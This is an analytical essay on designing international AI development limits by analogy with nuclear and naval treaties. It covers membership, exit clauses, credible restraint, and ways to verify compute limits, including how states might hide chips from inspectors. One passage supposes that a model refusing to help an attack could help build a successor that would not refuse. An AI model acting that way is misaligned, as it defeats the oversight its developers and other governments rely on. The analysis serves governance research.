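The treaty also cost its sponsors something, and they did not pay every state the same price. Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, modelled how they could divide up the payments. Let *z* be the influence that a state would gain over a local rival by being the only one of the two with nuclear weapons, and *c* the cost of building them. The founders offer a reward *a* for joining and threaten a penalty *d* for staying out. The state joins if

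*a* + *d* ≥ *z* − *c*.

A peaceful state with no nearby rival has a low *z* and needs little persuasion to join, but a state in a bitter rivalry may demand more than its membership is worth to the founders.

Suppose that 80 states would join for a reward of 1, 15 would join for 4, and five would join only for 12. A uniform offer that attracted all 100 would cost 1,200. If a treaty instead gave every member 1 and the founders privately gave 15 of them a further 3 each, the bill would be 140. Five states would remain outside, and the founders could use some of the savings to penalise them. (These numbers are invented, and they ignore the cost of negotiating each private deal.)

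Actual membership followed this pattern fairly closely. Mexico, Peru and Senegal, among others, ratified quickly on the treaty's terms alone. South Korea needed a private deal. When it tried to buy a French plant that could have produced plutonium for a bomb, the United States threatened to stop supplying a South Korean reactor and promised to keep its troops in the country. No offer persuaded India, Israel or Pakistan to join.

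One state's decision could also determine another's. In 1963 the Swedish prime minister, Tage Erlander, told the United States that Sweden could build nuclear weapons quickly, but that its decision would depend on West Germany. The superpowers restrained West Germany, which also removed Sweden's main reason to arm. Founders with limited money and influence should therefore start with the states whose decisions influence others.

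*The Nuclear Club* gives the cut-off date for official nuclear powers as 1 January 1967. The treaty opened for signature only in 1968, so a state could not qualify by rushing to test a bomb. If an AI agreement exempted models trained before some future date, companies and governments would have a strong incentive to finish their largest training runs before then.

The arrangement relied heavily on the sponsors' strength and willingness to cooperate. Bell and colleagues (2023) attribute the success of American policy to military, economic and nuclear-industry power, and to domestic agreement that made American promises believable. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* warns that competition among the United States, China and Russia is now eroding the cooperation that supported the treaty.

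### Four memberships for an AI agreement

Negotiators could start with the United States and China, with a wider group of leading AI states, with the states that control the chip supply chain, or with nearly every state.

| Members | Who could defeat the limit | What holdouts might be offered | Which companies the rules must reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and China | Either member, or the next most advanced state | Access to approved models, or sanctions if they approach the limit | American and Chinese developers, including their operations abroad |
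| Leading AI states | A member, or a developer that moves outside | Computing power for permitted uses and a say in later rules | Developers and cloud providers in every member state |
| Chip supply chain states | Smugglers, or an outsider that makes its own chips | Licensed chips in return for monitoring | Chipmakers, toolmakers and their customers |
| Nearly all states | A major power that leaves, or a member that can't police its territory | Technology, money and security promises | Every large developer and data-centre operator |

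An agreement between the United States and China alone would cover the most advanced developers. Scher and colleagues estimate that if both countries paused and nobody restrained the rest, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. This is a rough guess, but it suggests that two members might be enough for a short pause but not a long one.

The two governments would also have to bind their companies wherever they operate. American companies already build data centres overseas, including a very large campus announced in 2025 for the United Arab Emirates. A rule that applied only within the United States would encourage them to build more overseas. A company could also defeat the limit by publishing a model's weights, the numbers that define a trained model, since anyone with enough chips could then run the model or develop it further.

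Having only two members would be an advantage if they wanted to build controls into AI chips. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that distrustful blocs could each supply overlapping security components, so that neither had to rely on the other's. They think this would work best with only two blocs. Other countries could also trust the chips if they believed that the two blocs would not collude against them, though some governments would doubt that, given the nuclear precedent.

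A coalition of leading states would add countries such as Britain, France, Japan, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, which have capable developers or plenty of money for data centres. The next outsider would then take longer to catch up, but China might object that most of the new members are American allies. Giving each state one vote would strengthen that objection. The founders could instead keep decisions between themselves and win over the others through private deals, as Verdier recommends on the basis of a model.

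The existing groupings would be an awkward starting point, because they are mostly divided between the two rivals, the United States and China. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a research and testing group that first met in San Francisco in November 2024, included the United States, the European Union and several American allies, but not China. In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai, which it presented as a way to share AI's benefits and coordinate rules. Neither began with a binding limit on training or compute.

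An agreement among the states that control the AI chip supply chain would have more leverage with fewer members. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, a Dutch company makes the lithography machines needed to produce them, South Korea makes much of the memory, and the United States and Japan provide designs, tools and materials. Together they could refuse to sell to any buyer that rejected monitoring. In December 2025 the United States and several partners, including Japan and South Korea, signed the Pax Silica declaration on secure supply chains for AI. The declaration was meant to strengthen the partners' position, partly by reducing their dependence on China, rather than to limit what they build.

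A group of this kind can restrict China but can't reach an agreement with it unless China joins. Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, argued that without a cartel to regulate sales of nuclear technology, more suppliers enter the market and compete with one another. The United States and the Soviet Union were able to prevent this because both belonged to the suppliers' group. With AI chips, the United States is using its control of supply against China, which gives China a strong reason to become a second supplier. Every improvement in Chinese chips would then weaken the group's control over everyone else.

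Taiwan's status is a further problem, because Beijing regards the island as part of China and would not accept it as a party to a treaty between states. Nuclear diplomacy offers a possible solution. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects Taiwan's nuclear facilities under an arrangement that involves the United States, although the United Nations does not recognise Taiwan as a state. An AI agreement could similarly place inspectors in Taiwanese chip factories without deciding who governs the island.

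Near-universal membership would leave cheaters fewer countries to operate from, but many members would struggle to enforce the rules. Pakistan's A. Q. Khan sold centrifuge technology through a network of private suppliers, and a factory in Malaysia, a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, made parts for Libya's programme. In 2004 the United Nations Security Council responded by requiring every state to pass and enforce laws against such trade. A government that lacks the staff to inspect a factory would have at least as much trouble inspecting a data centre, whose computers could be used for almost anything.

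Holdouts would also be harder to compensate than they were in the nuclear case. A country could give up the bomb and still have reactors, and inspectors could usually tell which it was pursuing. The same advanced AI model may be useful for medicine, business and cyberattacks, so offering holdouts the benefits of AI could mean giving them some of the capability the agreement is supposed to limit. Letting holdouts use models that run on monitored computers in member states would reduce this danger but leave them dependent on their suppliers.

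The United Nations has the widest membership but the least authority over AI. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual dialogue among governments. The panel assesses evidence but does not prescribe policy, and its mandate excludes military uses. The panel could still give smaller countries an account of the risks that was not written by the United States or China, which might make them more willing to join a limit the two had already agreed on.

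## Can a commitment outlast the conditions that produced it?

An agreement with the right members can still fail if they later want to leave. Governments change, one rival grows faster than another, and new technology can make a limit pointless. Negotiators can prepare for this by setting terms for duration, exit and revision, and by requiring steps that would be expensive to undo, such as scrapping ships.

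A state risks less by signing if it can leave easily, but its rival can leave just as easily, which makes the rival's promise worth less. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state gains 2 from a limit if conditions stay favourable and loses 12 if they turn against it, which has a 20 percent chance of happening. A permanent limit has an expected value of 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 12 = −0.8, so the state refuses to sign. If it could leave in time to cut the loss to 3, the expected value would be 1.0. But if the rival's freedom to leave reduced the gain from 2 to less than 0.75, the state would refuse again.

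Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, counted more than 1,500 withdrawals from about 5,400 multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004. Some were routine, as when a state left an old labour convention because it had joined the revised one. Helfer compared exit clauses to insurance because they let governments accept deeper commitments than they would otherwise risk. His count excludes treaties between two states, so it is weak evidence of how often rivals leave arms agreements.

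Governments can also sign agreements for a limited time. In *Loosening the Ties That Bind* (2001), Koremenos modelled states that expect to gain from an agreement but don't know how the gains will be divided. They sign for a trial period, see who does better and then renegotiate. Longer terms make sense if renegotiation is expensive, or if events are so erratic that the parties would learn little from a short trial.

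One of her examples was the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The superpowers wanted it to be permanent, but West Germany, Italy and others were reluctant to give up nuclear weapons permanently before they knew what disadvantages the treaty would bring them. The negotiators settled on 25 years, after which the members would decide whether to extend it. In 1995 the members made it permanent. The trial period probably made the treaty easier to join, although the end of the Cold War also made it easier to extend.

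A fixed end date can tempt states to cheat in the last round, because they have no future cooperation left to lose. If both expect this, they have no reason to hold back in the round before, and the same reasoning can lead them to cheat in every earlier round. With Gan's payoffs, a modest chance of renewal is enough to prevent this. Cheating in the last round gains a state 0.7, but the state does better to comply if it sees at least a 12 percent chance of renewal at the end of each term. This assumes that each term lasts five rounds, that each round is worth 90 percent as much as the one before, and that cheating rules out renewal.

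### Battleships by ratio

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were planning battleship fleets they would struggle to afford. Japan spent about a third of its national budget on its navy in 1921. In February 1922 the three countries, with France and Italy, signed a treaty in Washington that capped each country's total tonnage of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). They scrapped or cancelled dozens of ships and stopped most new construction for ten years.

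Japan's limit was 60 percent of the American one. Many Japanese officers thought they needed 70 percent to defend the western Pacific, but American codebreakers had read Tokyo's instructions and knew that its delegates would accept less. In return, the United States and Britain promised not to strengthen their bases across much of the region. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) describes the limits on battleships and bases as an attempt to give defence the advantage in the Pacific. Without large forward bases, the American fleet would have struggled to attack Japan.

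The treaty had no inspectors. Each government told the others when it began a new capital ship and how large the ship would be, and the others relied on naval attachés, spies and newspapers to check. They could check the number of ships more reliably than the weight of each one.

The negotiators had limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but had not agreed on a total for cruisers. The navies soon began building cruisers as close to that size as they could. A conference in Geneva in 1927 failed because Britain wanted many small cruisers to protect its trade routes, while the United States wanted fewer, larger ones that could cross the Pacific. In 1929 Congress authorised 15 more large cruisers.

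The London Naval Treaty of 1930 closed the gap for the United States, Britain and Japan.

| Type of ship | Year of limit | United States (tons) | Britain (tons) | Japan (tons) | Japan as a share of the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships | 1922 | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 | 60% |
| Aircraft carriers | 1922 | 135,000 | 135,000 | 81,000 | 60% |
| Heavy cruisers | 1930 | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 | 60% |
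| Light cruisers | 1930 | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | 70% |
| Destroyers | 1930 | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70% |
| Submarines | 1930 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |

France and Italy refused to accept the new limits, which worried Britain, so the negotiators added an "escalator clause". If a country outside the agreement built ships that threatened a member's security, that member could exceed its limits after telling the others by how much and why. The others could then build more in proportion. The clause let Britain sign without knowing what France and Italy would do.

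The treaty split Japan's navy and government. In November 1930 a nationalist shot Prime Minister Osachi Hamaguchi, who had pushed the treaty through, and Hamaguchi died the following year. The army seized Manchuria in 1931, naval officers murdered another prime minister in 1932, and the navy then forced out many of the admirals who had supported the limits. By 1934 Japan was demanding naval equality with the United States and Britain.

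The Washington treaty was to run until at least the end of 1936, and any member could end it with two years' notice. Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, so the treaty expired for all five members on the earliest possible date. The 1930 limits expired on the same day. Japan walked out of a new conference in London in January 1936, and the United States, Britain and France signed a weaker treaty that limited the size of ships but not their total tonnage. It also had escalator clauses. Because Japan stayed out, the maximum battleship gun calibre rose from 14 to 16 inches, and in 1938 the members raised the maximum battleship size from 35,000 to 45,000 tons.

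The two years' notice worked fairly well as a warning. Japan had begun designing the *Yamato* by the time it gave notice, but waited until the limits had ended to build it. Britain began two battleships on 1 January 1937, the first day it was free to do so. Even with renewal almost hopeless, the navies would have gained little by starting a few months early, because a battleship took years to build and was hard to hide.

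Better terms could have prevented some of these problems. The treaty could have capped cruisers in 1922, which would have avoided eight years of competition. Its members could also have set different end dates for different ships, so that Japan couldn't end every limit with a single decision. Longer notice would have given the United States more time to build, though Congress had left the American navy below its treaty limits for years.

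No exit clause could have kept Japan's moderates in power or made the army leave China. A higher ratio for Japan might have weakened the treaty's opponents in Tokyo, but the United States and Britain would have had to accept a stronger Japanese navy just as Japan was conquering its neighbours. The treaties controlled battleships for about 14 years, a considerable achievement. They depended on a Japanese government that thought it couldn't win a race against the United States, and they ended after that government lost control of its forces.

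### Three nuclear treaties that ended

The ABM, INF and New START treaties each let a party withdraw if, in its own judgement, extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests.

| Treaty | Planned duration | Notice before exit | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABM, 1972 | Unlimited | Six months | The United States withdrew in June 2002 |
| INF, 1987 | Unlimited | Six months | The United States withdrew in August 2019 |
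| New START, 2010 | Ten years, plus one extension of up to five | Three months | Russia suspended it in 2023, and it expired in February 2026 |

The two treaties with no end date lasted 30 and 31 years, about twice as long as New START. This doesn't show that unlimited terms work better, because governments may choose such terms when they expect an agreement to suit them for a long time.

The ABM Treaty survived a serious violation. The Soviet Union built a radar at Krasnoyarsk that the treaty prohibited, and many Americans wanted to withdraw. *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* (Egel and Vaynman, 2021) recounts how the two governments kept the treaty, continued to negotiate new ones, and resolved the dispute in 1989. When the United States did withdraw, Russia was complying, according to Perkovich's *No Losers*. The missile defences that prompted the withdrawal were meant to defend against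 countries such as Iran and North Korea.

The United States had first tried to revise the treaty. In 2000 the Clinton administration asked Russia to allow a limited national missile defence, and Russia refused. Russia had little reason to agree, since the existing terms favoured it. The United States needed Russia's consent to change the treaty but not to leave it. An agreement is in most danger when only one side wants to change it, and revision clauses work less well in that case than when both sides do.

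The immediate consequences of leaving were minor. Russia abandoned START II, which had never taken effect, but it had signed a new treaty on warheads with the United States in May 2002, during the notice period. The longer-term effects are harder to measure. In 2018 Vladimir Putin presented weapons designed to get past missile defences and blamed the American withdrawal for them, although Russia might have developed some of them anyway. Perkovich adds that many governments now doubt that the United States will keep its agreements.

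Russia cheated on the INF Treaty, and the United States left it. The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 of testing a prohibited cruise missile, and gave notice of withdrawal in February 2019 after Russia continued to deny it. The treaty's inspections had ended on schedule in 2001. Perkovich suggests that when the military balance shifts against one party, that party becomes more interested in cheating or withdrawing unless the others adjust the terms. China was free to build intermediate-range missiles throughout, which bothered both Russia and the United States. In 2007 they invited other countries to join the ban, but none did.

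Both countries had destroyed all their missiles of this kind, but starting again proved easy. Sixteen days after the treaty ended, the United States tested a cruise missile from a land-based launcher. Destroying equipment delays rearmament less when a state keeps similar equipment for another purpose, in this case at sea. In August 2025 Russia said it no longer considered itself bound by its own promise not to deploy such missiles first.

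Perkovich observes that Russia has tended to cheat on agreements and the United States to withdraw from them, and that cheating may be less risky for a state without a free press or competing political parties. This is an argument for making withdrawal fairly easy, because a state that feels trapped may break the rules in secret, while leaving openly at least warns its rivals.

However, leaving an agreement is a poor response to another party's cheating. Egel and Vaynman point out that it destroys the whole agreement, including the parts that still work. The United States left the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed surveillance flights, after Russian violations. It gave up a source of information it had used during Russia's 2014 intervention in Ukraine and could share with allies without exposing its spies. Egel and Vaynman prefer penalties that a party can impose from inside an agreement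 and lift once the violation stops.

### Since the end of New START

Russia suspended New START without withdrawing from it, as The Moscow Times' *US and Russia Shrug as Landmark Nuclear Treaty Expires* (2026) notes, though the treaty had no provision for suspension. This let Russia deny the United States information without formally abandoning the limits on warheads. A month later, a Russian diplomat said that Moscow would no longer share even its notices of missile tests (Isachenkov, 2023, *Russia stops sharing missile test info with US, opens drills*). Russia then said that it would still give notice of launches under a separate 1988 agreement. That smaller agreement outlasted New START, probably because it was easy to keep.

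New START also allowed only one extension, so once the two sides had used it, any further limits would need a new treaty or informal promises. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep the central limits for another year if the United States did the same. Donald Trump said in January 2026, "If it expires, it expires" (Arms Control Association, *Trump on New START*, 2026). The United States had not answered the offer when the treaty expired, according to Liang's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (2026).

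A second extension clause would have made it easier to continue New START, but there is little sign that Trump would have used it. He wanted a new treaty that included China, and RFE/RL pointed out that New START had also left out Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons. Soon after the treaty expired, Russia's foreign minister said that Moscow would respect the old limits as long as Washington did. Christopher Yeaw, the American official responsible for arms control, said he knew of no "gentlemen's agreement" to respect them, according to Antiwar.com's *State Department Official*.

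Relations have hardly changed since. In late September the Kremlin said that talks on a replacement should have started "yesterday" because they would take a long time (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). On 11 November Russia and its military allies formally expressed regret that nobody had accepted its offer to keep the New START status quo, according to the state-run Sputnik (2026, *CSTO Regret That Russia's Idea to Keep Status Quo of New START*). Eight days later in Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Putin promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date for it and announced no arms control talks (The Korea Times, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*). China still refuses to negotiate three-way reductions because its arsenal is much smaller.

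Both countries are meanwhile replacing old missiles. The United States tested a Minuteman III on 17 November, its third such test of the year, and is preparing up to 450 silos for the missile's successor, the Sentinel (London Business News' *US tests nuclear missile launch system as replacement for ageing Minuteman fleet*). The US Air Force said it had scheduled the test years in advance. Russia has loaded a new Yars missile, which can carry up to four warheads, into a silo as part of its 2026 rearmament plan, according to Cotidianul's *VIDEO Rusia*.

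None of this shows that either side has exceeded the old limits. The Federation of American Scientists reported that both had planned their new forces assuming that neither would exceed them. But both have spare warheads and room for them on existing missiles, so they could expand fairly quickly. New START capped launchers at 800, including those not in use, partly to prevent a sudden build-up. But it did not require either side to destroy the warheads it took off its missiles, so those cuts were much easier to reverse than the scrapping of a battleship.

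### Limits on a moving technology

Limits on battleship tonnage stayed meaningful for years because a ton of battleship in 1930 was not very different from a ton in 1922. AI developers, by contrast, keep finding ways to do more with the same compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. At that rate, four years after a limit was set, a training run at that limit would achieve what would initially have taken 64 times as much compute. An agreement that stopped large experiments would probably slow this progress, but the limit would still need to fall over time.

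A naval escalator clause raises the limits when an outsider builds more, and members rarely object to being allowed to build. An AI agreement would also need a way to lower its limits, which is harder because companies may already have built data centres or trained models that the new limit would prohibit. The parties could agree in advance on a formula that lowers the limit automatically unless they vote to stop it. They would then argue about the formula once, before either side knew exactly whom it would hurt.

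Proposals for slowing AI differ in when the restraint would end. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter called for a pause of at least six months. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2024) proposed that governments prevent superintelligence for 20 years. The *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) called for a ban until there is broad scientific consensus that superintelligence can be developed safely, along with strong public support.

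A six-month pause is easy to accept but encourages rivals to use it to prepare for its end, as Britain did with its battleships. A 20-year ban would give safety researchers more time, but the agreement would have to survive several changes of government in Washington. Making the end depend on scientific consensus fits the purpose best, but a government that wanted to resume could claim that scientists already agreed. The parties would have to decide beforehand who judges the evidence and whether one of them could block the decision.

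Scher and colleagues drafted an agreement with no end date and much stricter exit terms than the nuclear treaties. A state would have to give a year's notice and spend that year proving that it could not build dangerous AI after leaving, which would mean giving up or disabling its large groups of chips. These terms could keep a smaller state in the agreement. But the United States or China would leave only if it thought its supreme interests were at stake, and would then be very unlikely to surrender its chips. It might also refuse to sign if it could never safely leave.

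### Promising not to use a lead

Some governments may fear what a rival would do with advanced AI more than they fear the race itself. The leader would then have to promise to show restraint once it was much stronger, and Fearon thought a rising state could not make that kind of promise believable. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States might make such a promise believable. They assume that AI could give the country a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning that it could get its way in any dispute indefinitely. They are not sure this is possible, but a rival might fear it enough to start a war to prevent it.

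In the model, the leader is either restrained or aggressive, and its rival can't tell which. The rival can attack before the leader gains its advantage, in which case both sides lose *c*, or it can wait. If it waits and the leader is aggressive, the rival loses *V*, which is larger than *c*. The rival therefore waits only if it puts the chance that the leader is aggressive at *c*/*V* or less. For example, if the rival would lose 2 by attacking and 10 by being dominated, it attacks when it puts that chance above 20 percent.

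A public promise could help by exposing the leader to a penalty for breaking its word. But it restrains an aggressive leader only if the penalty is at least as large as the gain from domination. Patell and Guest doubt that damage to a country's reputation would be enough. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and a country that dominated the world would need other countries' goodwill less.

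Spending money to show good faith works even less well. An aggressive leader gains more than a restrained one from avoiding an early war, so it would willingly spend the same amount and wait. This reasoning casts doubt on expensive gestures in an AI agreement. Dismantling a data centre, for example, reassures a rival only if it makes later aggression harder or less rewarding.

Patell and Guest consider three more drastic mechanisms, all of which they call speculative.

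| Mechanism | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Escrow | The leader keeps valuable assets abroad and loses them if it breaks its promise | The assets may be worth little beside world domination, or the leader may seize them back |
| Active shields | Weapons can fire only after an enemy attacks | Either side might deceive the sensors, and the leader might build other weapons |
| Automatic degradation | A first strike by the leader shuts down some of its own key systems | A false alarm could cripple an innocent country |

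Escrow is the easiest to imagine because the leader could place AI chips in another country and still use them remotely. If the leader attacked, the host could destroy the chips. The chips could stay abroad indefinitely, so nobody would have to decide when to return them. But the host would have to be willing to defy a country that had just become overwhelmingly powerful, and the rival would have to believe that the host would do so.

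More ordinary measures could provide some reassurance sooner. American companies could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave, and Congress could demand to be consulted before a first strike. That demand would need to cover AI-enabled attacks, which might involve no soldiers and be over in a day. A failed bill from 2014 defined a significant conflict as combat involving members of the armed forces and lasting more than a week, which would exclude such an attack.

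Each measure also has to hold if the leader itself changes. A government that sincerely wants restraint may lose an election, or may change its mind once domination looks easy. Its AI systems will change too. Even if a rival could confirm that one model would refuse to help with an attack, that model might help build a successor that wouldn't refuse. Patell and Guest note that a system designed to preserve its rules in every later generation would also be dangerous, because people might be unable to correct a mistake in those rules.

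Patell and Guest are more hopeful about an uncertain rival. Suppose it sees a 50 percent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 60 percent chance that the United States would then get one first, and an 80 percent chance that the United States would use it. Together, these make the danger 24 percent, just above the 20 percent at which the rival would attack. If modest measures reduced the chance of use from 80 to 60 percent, the danger would fall to 18 percent and the rival would wait. The same measures would fail if the rival were sure that the United States was about to gain an advantage.

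A temporary promise may be enough, because a rival that expects to catch up within a few years needs reassurance only until then. Patell and Guest suggest that the leader could leave assets in escrow for a fixed period after its AI reached an agreed level, and that the two sides could use that time to negotiate a more lasting settlement. The leader would have to let its rival catch up, or offer it some other protection, before the period ended.

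## Can AI development be checked at a price rivals would accept?

A state that accepts a rival's promise of restraint, even a temporary one, still has to know whether the rival is keeping it. This is difficult with AI because the same chips, code and engineers can serve a hospital, a company or an army. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, studied how this overlap affected arms control for 24 technologies and rated each on two scales. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. When military and civilian uses look alike, inspectors have to look closely, and if the technology is also widely used, close inspection exposes secrets that have nothing to do with the agreement.

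Civilian and military nuclear programmes can use the same enrichment plants, so states needed inspectors to tell the two programmes apart. But nuclear technology had few other uses, and the inspectors learned little about the rest of a country's forces. West German officials worried in 1967 that Soviet inspectors would steal reactor technology, but mentioned no wider danger to the country's security.

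Anti-satellite weapons were difficult on both scales. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and the armed forces relied on satellites for much of what they did. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked for a ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The United States refused, but struggled to find a way to prove that the Shuttle was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify and that inspections could reveal too much. Three rounds of talks failed between 1978 and 1989.

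Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone" and expect AI to fall into it. Of the five technologies they placed in it, only biotechnology had an arms control agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification system. Their forecast for AI goes beyond their data because they left out technologies that only improve other weapons, as AI often does. They suggest limiting what states do with AI instead of what they build, but acknowledge that others could then respond only after the damage was done. That would offer little protection if an AI system gave its owner a decisive lead.

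If a limit on training covers every run above a certain size, inspectors only have to tell large training runs from other uses of the same chips, not military AI from civilian AI. The parts of AI differ greatly on the two scales that Vaynman and Volpe apply to AI as a single technology.

| Part of AI development | How recognisable a violation is | What a close look exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Large training clusters | The building is easy to find, but training and serving customers look alike from outside | Models, customers' data and any military work on the same chips |
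| Small clusters | They look like ordinary server rooms | The same secrets, at many more businesses |
| Algorithms | A discovery may exist only in a few people's notes | The discovery itself |
| Model weights | Anyone can copy and rename the file | The model itself |

Algorithms and model weights are the hardest parts of AI development to check in a way rivals would accept, because inspecting them could mean handing them to a rival. Large clusters of AI chips are the easiest to limit, so most proposals begin with chips.

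### Six kinds of check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) recommends combining several largely independent checks, so that one can catch what another misses. If six checks each had a 30 percent chance of exposing a violation, together they would have an 88 percent chance. That figure assumes the checks fail independently, but a state that controls its data centres and intimidates their staff could defeat several at once.

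| Check | What it can detect | What it reveals to a rival | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaring and counting chips | Declared chips that go missing | How many chips there are, and where | Usable now |
| Searching from outside | Large undeclared data centres | Only what satellites and spies can already see | Usable now |
| Inspecting sites | False declarations, or chips running when they should be off | Equipment, layout and perhaps the work | Usable now, with consent |
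| Testing declared training runs | Work that doesn't match the declaration | Code, data and weights, unless a trusted facility does the test | Needs development |
| Hardware that reports or enforces rules | Prohibited training as it happens | Possibly only whether the chip is complying | Needs development |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Any violation, including secret research | Whatever the staff know | Usable now |

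### Counting chips and finding hidden ones

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips more than buildings, because a developer can spread a training run over many sites but only a few companies can make advanced chips. Each government would declare its chips, and inspectors would count them and install cameras to confirm that none were removed. Governments could start this immediately.

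Future chips could also report their location by answering signals from servers around the world, since the delay in each reply shows roughly how far away a chip is. This would reveal less than a visit by inspectors. However, a state that extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location, so the chips would need better security.

A count misses chips that nobody declared. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research organisation Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. Epoch AI attributed another 1.12 million to China, and the rest belonged to smaller or unknown owners. Some chips already get past export controls. Epoch AI describes an American case in which prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, which then went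 to China.

Satellites could find some of the undeclared chips. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, and its cooling equipment looks out of place on such a small building. In one test, an image classifier found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts but none of the smaller ones. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100s resembles that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container. These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a state were trying to, Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

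A state is unlikely to hide an AI data center in the sea. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, found that heat sensors would probably miss a working underwater site, but that satellites and ship tracking might detect its construction. Repairs would also be a severe problem. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100 chips, unexpected faults interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days. Teague and colleagues think a state would be more likely to build underground or disguise the site as a factory.

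### If a state hid one chip in a hundred

Suppose that a state owns a million H100s and hides 1 percent of them, or 10,000. The time it needs for a secret training run is

*T* = *C*/(*N* × *f* × *u*),

where *C* is the number of operations in the run (FLOP), *N* is the number of chips, *f* is the top speed of each chip and *u* is the share of that speed the run achieves. Teague and colleagues give figures that put an H100's top speed at about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. Assume that the run achieves 40 percent of this, and that the chips work as one cluster without long interruptions. Each chip then performs about 3.4 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations a day.

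| Size of run (FLOP) | 1,000 hidden chips (0.1%) | 10,000 hidden chips (1%) | 100,000 hidden chips (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>24</sup> | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10<sup>25</sup> | 10 months | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10<sup>26</sup> | 8 years | 10 months | 29 days |
| 10<sup>27</sup> | 80 years | 8 years | 10 months |

By the same arithmetic, Llama 3's 54 days on 16,384 chips come to about 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which would take the 10,000 hidden chips about three months. Newer chips would be faster, but chips scattered over many sites would probably be slower. If the run achieved only 20 percent of top speed, every time in the table would double.

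Proposed limits on the computation used in a training run vary by a factor of a thousand. Of the four proposals Koopmanschap and Barten list, one by Scher and colleagues would ban runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, another would set the limit at 10<sup>25</sup>, and two, including *A Narrow Path*, would set it at 10<sup>27</sup>. A state with 10,000 hidden chips could reach the lowest limit in three days but would need eight years to reach the highest.

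Strict limits therefore require a much more accurate count. To rule out the state reaching 10<sup>24</sup> operations within a year, inspectors would have to account for all but about 80 of its million chips. For a limit of 10<sup>25</sup> they could miss 800, and for 10<sup>27</sup>, 80,000. Satellites might be accurate enough for the loosest limit but not for the others. This fits the monitoring threshold of 16 H100s in the draft by Scher and colleagues, since that many chips would need about five years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>.

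### Checking what known chips are doing

The easiest thing to check about a chip is that it is switched off. Koopmanschap and Barten propose shutting down the whole site as a last resort if other monitoring leaves doubts. Inspectors would learn almost nothing about the owner's models, but the owner would lose the use of very expensive equipment.

If the chips stay on, negotiators could try to make permitted work look different from prohibited work. Soviet missiles and space rockets became easier to tell apart in a similar way. In the early 1960s, they used the same boosters and launch sites, so satellites could not reliably distinguish them. By the early 1970s, the missiles were in silos. Vaynman and Volpe think this change helped make SALT I possible without inspectors, whereas Coe and Vaynman had emphasised better satellites.

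Scher and Thiergart suggest creating such a difference deliberately. Chips could work in groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry text answers to customers, but not the much larger amount of data that groups must exchange to train a model together efficiently. Inspectors would need access to the cables but not to the code. Scher and Thiergart think this would require only minor changes to existing technology. The method would stop working if developers learned to train large models with much less communication between chips.

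Checking a declared training run is more intrusive. The developer saves copies of the weights at intervals and records which data it used. An inspector then reruns a short stretch of the training from one copy and checks that the result matches the next copy. If the declared work accounts for all the computing the chips could have done, no capacity was left for a secret run.

The rerun uses the developer's weights, data and code, so it needs a small computing facility that both governments trust. Baker and colleagues list building such facilities among the unfinished tasks, along with tests for fake records designed to pass the check. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates this kind of proof as needing research and development.

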